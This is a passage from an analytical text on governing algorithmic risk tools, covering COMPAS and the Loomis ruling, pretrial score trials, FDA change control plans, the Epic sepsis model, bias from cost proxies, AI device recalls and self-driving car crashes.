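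Which error matters more depends partly on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the races is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 30 days in jail, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 6.4 more days on average than white defendants who did not. If a flag brought drug treatment, white defendants might have the stronger complaint, because the score missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones. A court can therefore reduce the unfairness without changing the score, by making the consequences of a flag milder.

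Using arrests as a proxy for offending complicates Northpointe's defence more than the theorem does. Northpointe claims that equal scores mean equal risk, but the data show only equal risk of arrest. If police were more likely to arrest Black residents for the same conduct, Black defendants would have offended less often than white defendants with the same score, and COMPAS would overstate the danger from Black defendants while passing every test of calibration. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, because they also treat an arrest as proof of a crime. Arrest records alone cannot show how large the effect is.

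### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in July 2016, less than two months after ProPublica published its article, which the court cited. Prosecutors said the defendant, Eric Loomis, had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high on all three risk scores, but warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still cited them when arguing about the sentence. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

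Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process in three ways, and the court rejected each argument. He said he could not check a secret formula, and the justices replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report and argue that the score was wrong. He objected to being sentenced on group data, but they held that a judge who also weighs other factors is still sentencing an individual. He also objected to the use of gender, but the court thought that counting it made the score more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS counted gender.

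The court nonetheless restricted the score. A judge may use it to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. And every report containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings:

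- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant rechecking as populations change.
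- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

This is close to what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. The justices agreed unanimously on the result without having to choose between ProPublica's definition of fairness and Northpointe's. The court also said that officials should drop or rewrite a warning when the evidence changes.

The limits on using the score are hard to enforce. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. That may have been true, but a judge who had relied heavily on the score could say the same thing and list the same other reasons, and an appeal court would have little way of telling. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, a distinction that lies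 mostly in a judge's private reasoning.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record. She said her colleagues had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Although, in her words, "the court needed all the help it could get", they had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The warnings probably don't change many decisions. Loomis's own report already carried the most important one, yet both the prosecutor and the judge cited the scores. The court's warnings also don't tell judges how much to adjust. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders can't tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7, treat it as a 5 or ignore it. No published trial seems to have compared sentences with and without the warnings. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with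 judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. Interviews can't show what those judges would have decided without a score, but written warnings are unlikely to deter judges who use scores this way.

### What happens when judges get a score

In court, a person makes the decision and may ignore the risk score, but most of the argument about COMPAS concerned the score's errors. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges in Virginia, a state often held up as a national model, varied widely in their use of risk assessment at sentencing and disagreed about whether it was useful.

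Kentucky went further and made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the change. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reviewed both Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it.

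A study of a new law cannot fully separate the score's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one with a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a person's age and eight details of their current charge and criminal history, but not their race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second step combines these with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return.

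*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how clerks calculated the score for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They gave the printout to the court official deciding on bail only if the case number ended in an even digit. Case numbers ran in sequence, so nobody could choose which group a defendant was in.

The decisions were hard to judge because, when an official sets cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the randomisation to address this problem. Both halves should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature bond. If officials in one half released more of these people, they must have set cash bail for correspondingly fewer. The researchers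 could therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the halves without knowing either rate.

They and Imai's team analysed the first 1,891 cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gave the final results for the whole trial.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds, first 1,891 cases | 705 of 943 (75%) | 705 of 948 (74%) |
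| Decisions matching the recommendation, first 1,891 cases | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bonds for people scoring 5 for new crime, whole trial | 58% | 45% |
| People who committed a new crime before their case ended, whole trial | 27% | 28% |

The score changed which people got a signature bond more than it changed how many got one. Danser and colleagues found no significant effect on new crime, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Using the earlier data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that officials who saw the score made about as many mistakes as officials who didn't.

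Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the score did not separate people well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail seems to have had little effect. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people, so even an excellent score could have improved little.

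According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, following the recommendation automatically would probably have led to more needless cash bail, particularly for non-white defendants, even though race is not an input. Whether officials did better than the score depends on how bad needless bail is relative to missing an offender. For violent crime, officials did better if that ratio is at least 0.35. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is 2.6 to 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the ratio between about 0.07 and 0.38. Over most of that range, the trial doesn't show whether officials or the score did better. The analysis covers about 40% of the trial's cases, and the final results did not include a similar comparison.

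The trial was limited to one county, and officials who saw scores in half their cases may have applied what they learned to the other half, which would hide some of the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how the design of such trials can alter the measured effect on judges. Results from other places differ. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time, so the score may account for little of this result.

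For governance, the order of events in Dane County matters as much as the result. People who disagreed about fairness could all accept a trial, and the county deserves praise for running one. But a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that clerks would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final results. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported those results frankly and still described the score as a tool that officials use but need not follow. The trial had no rule for what would happen to the score if it failed.

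### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

Courts still use these tools. MDRC counts more than 40 jurisdictions that have adopted the Public Safety Assessment, and some now check it against their own defendants, as the *Loomis* court wanted Wisconsin to do with COMPAS. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advised officials to limit their use of the missed-court score when deciding on services. They also asked the county to clarify its procedures for overriding the tool and to monitor how overrides affect decisions. A county can act on that advice without settling which definition of fairness is right.

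Reformers increasingly treat the score as one part of a larger programme. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) studied New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, where officials cut the use of jail through measures ranging from community treatment to a validated risk tool. It concluded that such changes can strengthen public safety, but as in Mecklenburg County, it is hard to separate the tool's effect from that of the other reforms.

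Researchers are also continuing the trials. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision without a live hearing, using paper files that the researchers also obtained. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes told officials about a defendant's job or family, and the researchers had no record of it.

*Triage Score* proposes a counterfactual risk score, which accounts for how a person would behave under different decisions. This changes what the score predicts, which the dispute over COMPAS had largely left unquestioned. If Danser and colleagues are right that bail affects the conduct of only one arrested person in twenty, a judge gains little from a list of the riskiest defendants and would do better to know whose conduct bail would change.

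## Medical software that changes after approval

Learning systems are in some ways easier to govern in medicine than in the courts. People disagree about what a criminal risk score is for, but nearly everyone agrees that medical software should benefit patients. The United States also has an experienced regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many clinical programs as medical devices. But developers keep changing their models after the FDA has reviewed them, and some widely used programs can reach hospitals without any review.

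### Three routes to market

A company usually brings a device to the US market in one of three ways. It can file a 510(k) submission showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. If there is no predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification, and the FDA can then set special requirements for that type of device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that nearly all AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, which does not require a prospective test on people.

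All three routes suit a product that stays much the same once it is on sale. A company with a 510(k) clearance must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. A company with premarket approval must file again before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Companies record smaller changes in their own files.

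This works well enough for an X-ray machine that gets a new part every few years, but retraining a model can change all of its weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights whether the change matters. A developer that files for every new version may leave hospitals using an old model for months when a better one is ready. If the developer never retrains the model, its performance may slowly decline as new data diverges from the data it was trained on.

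### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The agency floated the idea in 2019, Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the current guidance for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out that August. The developer submits the plan together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the developer can make the changes in the plan without filing again. The plan has three parts:

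- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the developer intends to make and how the device should perform after them.
- The modification protocol explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how the developer will reduce the risks.

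The plan may cover models that engineers retrain by hand and models that update themselves. According to the 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several sites. The guidance is not binding, but it rests on a binding law that lets the FDA require a developer to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan. Developers should also use the labelling to tell users that a plan exists and what has changed under it, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

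Suppose a developer sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The FDA has cleared it for scanners from two manufacturers, and the developer expects to add a third, whose images are grainier. Its plan might be as follows.

1. The planned change is to retrain the model on images from the third manufacturer's scanners and accept those images as input. The condition, the patients and the users stay the same.
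2. The developer will train on images from eight hospitals and test on images from four others, covering 400 patients with a collapsed lung and 1,600 without. Radiologists will label the test images without seeing the software's answers.
3. The performance floor is a sensitivity of 90%, where sensitivity means the share of collapsed lungs the software finds. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach the floor. The developer sets a similar floor for correctly clearing healthy patients, and results on the two older scanners may not fall by more than one percentage point.
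4. The impact assessment names the main danger, which is that the new images make the model worse on the old ones. The developer will release the update to a few hospitals first and keep the previous version ready.

For an observed sensitivity s among n patients with the condition, the lower end of the interval is roughly

s − 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If the retrained model finds 372 of the 400 collapsed lungs, s is 0.93 and the lower end is 0.905, so the model passes. If it found 93 out of only 100, s would be the same but the lower end would be 0.88, and the model would fail. The plan should therefore specify the size of the test set as well as the floor.

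| What happens | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| The model finds 372 of 400 and meets the other conditions | Release the update and revise the labelling |
| The model finds 364 of 400 (lower end 0.88) | Keep the old version on sale and try again under the protocol |
| The developer wants to lower the floor to 85% | File a new submission |
| The developer wants the software to find broken ribs too | File a new submission, because the intended use has changed |

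Letting the developer "try again" is a weak point. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% would pass this test by luck about one time in forty. With twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. Attempts on the same images are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but a developer could still unintentionally tune the model to the test. A careful protocol would limit the number of attempts or require new images.

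Congress also requires a competitor that uses the software as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, ignoring later changes made under the plan. Otherwise each product could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent.

The plan gives the FDA a way to govern future versions of software that nobody has seen yet. Someone still has to make the value judgment that missing one collapsed lung in ten is tolerable, but they have to make it before they know the result. Dane County's trial of bail scores had no rule set in advance for what would follow a disappointing result. Developers have started to use these plans, and Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised them through all three routes.

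### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that was meant to give early warning of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score can trigger an alert.

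Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in the University of Michigan's hospital system. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, about the same as COMPAS's AUC for defendants in Broward County.

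| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of cases and leave the AUC unchanged.

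Most of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will notice, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Both sides wanted to treat sepsis early. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis.

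*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) supports Michigan's result. It combined three studies of the first model, covering 11 sites, and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not have learned much from the average about how well the model would work on its own patients.

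In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model and can learn from each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

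| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, and its results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Epic made this improvement by fixing faults that outsiders had pointed out. But the threshold row shows that a threshold that suits one hospital can work badly at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. The last row reflects Epic's advice against using first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet. The researchers excluded those cases when they calculated the AUC.

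Nurses also see more false alarms than the table suggests, because the same patient can trigger many alerts. If each score above the threshold counts as a separate alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing anyone the scores, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The software had become entrenched, in Collingridge's sense, only a few years after its first release. The live alerts also complicate the evidence. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the case it had predicted. Sepsis rates at the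 four sites did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did manage a silent test. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they trained the second version on records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the results. They then checked the same scores against three official or widely used definitions of sepsis.

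| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Judging hospitals' quality of care | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

One definition finds more than twice as many cases as another, so a vendor could improve its reported AUC by changing the definition without changing the model. The choice of patients affects the AUC even more. About two-thirds of the visits were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and most such patients are easy to rank as low-risk. Among people admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, and the lower figure would matter more to a ward nurse.

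Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Software the FDA does not review

A change control plan applies only to software that the law treats as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians decide what to do. Two law firm publications, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), explain the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must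 be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The developer makes the initial judgment about whether a product qualifies. If it does, the developer can ignore the FDA's device rules both before and after the product goes on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A tool like Epic's can therefore spread through hundreds of hospitals without a regulator checking its accuracy figures.

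A sepsis alert probably doesn't qualify. It seems to fit the early conditions, since it processes laboratory results and vital signs and advises clinicians. But a nurse who sees a score of 37 from a proprietary model can hardly review how the model reached it, especially while the patient is deteriorating. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can still bring software under FDA oversight.

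The FDA revised its reading of the exemption in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote. The new version keeps the four statutory conditions but applies them less strictly. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

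There is a sensible case for the change, since sometimes only one treatment is appropriate and a developer shouldn't have to list poor alternatives to stay exempt. But a clinician who gets one answer has less to compare it with and may be more inclined to accept it, a tendency known as automation bias. The exemption then depends heavily on the clinician's ability to check the software's reasoning, the condition that is hardest for complex models to meet.

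The exemption also leaves each hospital to decide what to check when exempt software changes. Epic replaced one type of model with another and let hospitals retrain it on their own patients. A developer of a regulated device would have needed a new submission or an authorised plan for such changes, with test data and pass marks. Outside researchers did some of the checking, but the Michigan study appeared about three years after the first version's release, and the four-system study more than three years after the second's.

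### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

The hypothetical hospital group that used bills as a proxy for need has a real counterpart. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, including attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply models of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. The study was based on unusual access to one hospital's scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

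The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same scores. The model did not use race as an input.

The model predicted cost, as its developer had intended, and was close to calibrated on it. Among patients with a middling score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of obstacles to care such as transport, work, and distrust or discrimination in the health system. The scores were therefore badly calibrated on illness.

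To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation relied on patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, the team also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

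Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. As with judges and bail scores, human review was not a reliable safeguard.

The researchers told the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the data and the training method but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

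The repair took little effort and required no agreement on a theory of fairness, because the developer already claimed to be predicting health needs. But it was incomplete. A count of diagnosed conditions also depends on seeing a doctor, so it probably still understates illness among people who have trouble getting care. The researchers also accepted the industry's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which may not be true. Nothing obliged other developers to make the same correction.

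### What recalls reveal

Most of what outsiders know about faults in authorised AI devices comes from recalls. Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, most of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

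Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, make the link look less certain. Of the 903 devices they followed to August 2024, companies or the FDA had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. But the rate was also higher for devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%). After the researchers accounted for this and other differences, most of the gap between devices with and without a study disappeared. For a typical device, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with uncertainty ranges that overlapped almost completely.

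A hospital may not learn much even from a reported study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which covers the same 903 devices, found clinical studies for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Four of those 13 had details of the study's design, and one had separate results for men and women.

Recalls are a poor measure of safety because somebody has to notice a fault first. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find a problem. A faulty model won't appear in the figures if nobody checks it, or if its developer fixes it in an update without calling it a recall.

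Routine reporting does not fill the gap. Ren and colleagues searched both the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no reports for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Unless the search missed reports filed under other names, a hospital watching these sources would have had no warning about those 22 devices. Such reporting also works best for sudden failures. A nurse may report a monitor that shuts down, but no single patient's case would reveal that a model now misses 15% of collapsed lungs, up from 7%.

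Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests or issuing clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. An expiring clearance resembles a sunset clause for a single product. It would let patients use a promising device while the evidence comes in, but it would cost small developers more than large ones, and hospitals would need a fallback for any device whose clearance lapsed. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA proposed recommendations for managing AI devices over their whole life. A year later it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

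For now, a hospital that wants to know how a model performs on its own patients generally has to test it itself, as Michigan did. Many hospitals have the records to do this but lack the statisticians, and Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally.

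## Automated driving without an agreed level of safety

When Uber began testing self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona, no regulator had to approve the software first. On the night of 18 March 2018 one of the cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates such accidents without assigning legal blame, used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

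### Uber in Tempe

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
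| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it kept treating her as an object that had just appeared. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even the pedestrian label might not have helped at once, because the software assumed no destination for people away from a crosswalk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

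The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber defined an emergency as a need to brake harder or more abruptly than set limits. It had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency, to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The operator got no alert during that second. By then the car could not stop in time, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

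Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. A hospital makes a similar choice when it sets the threshold for an alert, but Uber was choosing for everyone on the road. The software's inconsistent labels probably did more harm than the delay. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from Herzberg when the software first labelled her a bicycle, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits.

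Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which it considered incompatible with its own system, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). That left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and faulted Uber for doing too little about it. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff.

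People who disagree about how safe a self-driving car should be can still agree that its developer needs a safety plan. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed Arizona's transport department for weak oversight. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to require safety assessments from companies that test such cars (NHTSA, 2020). By then NHTSA had published three rounds of guidance, none of which explained how to evaluate an automated driving system.

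### Cruise in San Francisco

Five years later Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise says its software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic, which makes sense after a minor scrape, and dragged her about 20 feet forward.

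Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators after the incident. Cruise staff had meant to show officials the full video, but a poor connection prevented this in some meetings. Nobody told the officials that the car had dragged the woman, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself", Fortune (2024) reports. Some employees already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who were briefing the officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The company's leaders were preoccupied with making sure reporters knew that a human driver had hit her first.

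California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October, the date given in Luu's condensed version of the law firm's report. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, also suspended Cruise's permit. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

The department's two reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Only the first required a judgment about risk, since a regulator can punish a company for withholding facts without knowing how many crashes per million miles are tolerable. But this kind of enforcement works only if the regulator eventually finds out what was withheld, and Cruise held the video. Even Quinn Emanuel's inquiry had gaps. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors, Cruise's parent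 company, and that its report does not cover discussions inside General Motors.

### Why nobody could prove safety first

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, showed in 2016 why it would not work for regulators to demand proof of safety before letting such cars onto the road. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so deaths are far too rare for a test fleet to measure.

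Suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. If its true death rate were the same as human drivers', the probability of such a clean record would be

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, n has to be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The same reasoning gives the other rows below. With one death, the mileage has to be high enough that a fleet no better than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of one death or none.

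| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no worse than human drivers', after no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, after one death | 435 million | 20 years |
| Its own death rate to within 20%, if that rate is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Injury rate no worse than human drivers', after no injuries | 3.9 million | 2 months |

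The last row uses the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for 2013. Injuries are common enough that a fleet can produce useful evidence about them fairly soon, though a car that avoids minor crashes might still be bad at avoiding fatal ones. A test fleet would also have to drive the same mix of roads as the human drivers it is compared with. Developers keep changing the software, as they do with medical systems, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

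One objection is that the calculation is based only on miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions first, and that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. This is a fair point and reduces the number of miles needed, but the size of the reduction depends on how much someone trusts the simulations, track tests and design reviews, and much of that evidence belongs to the developer.

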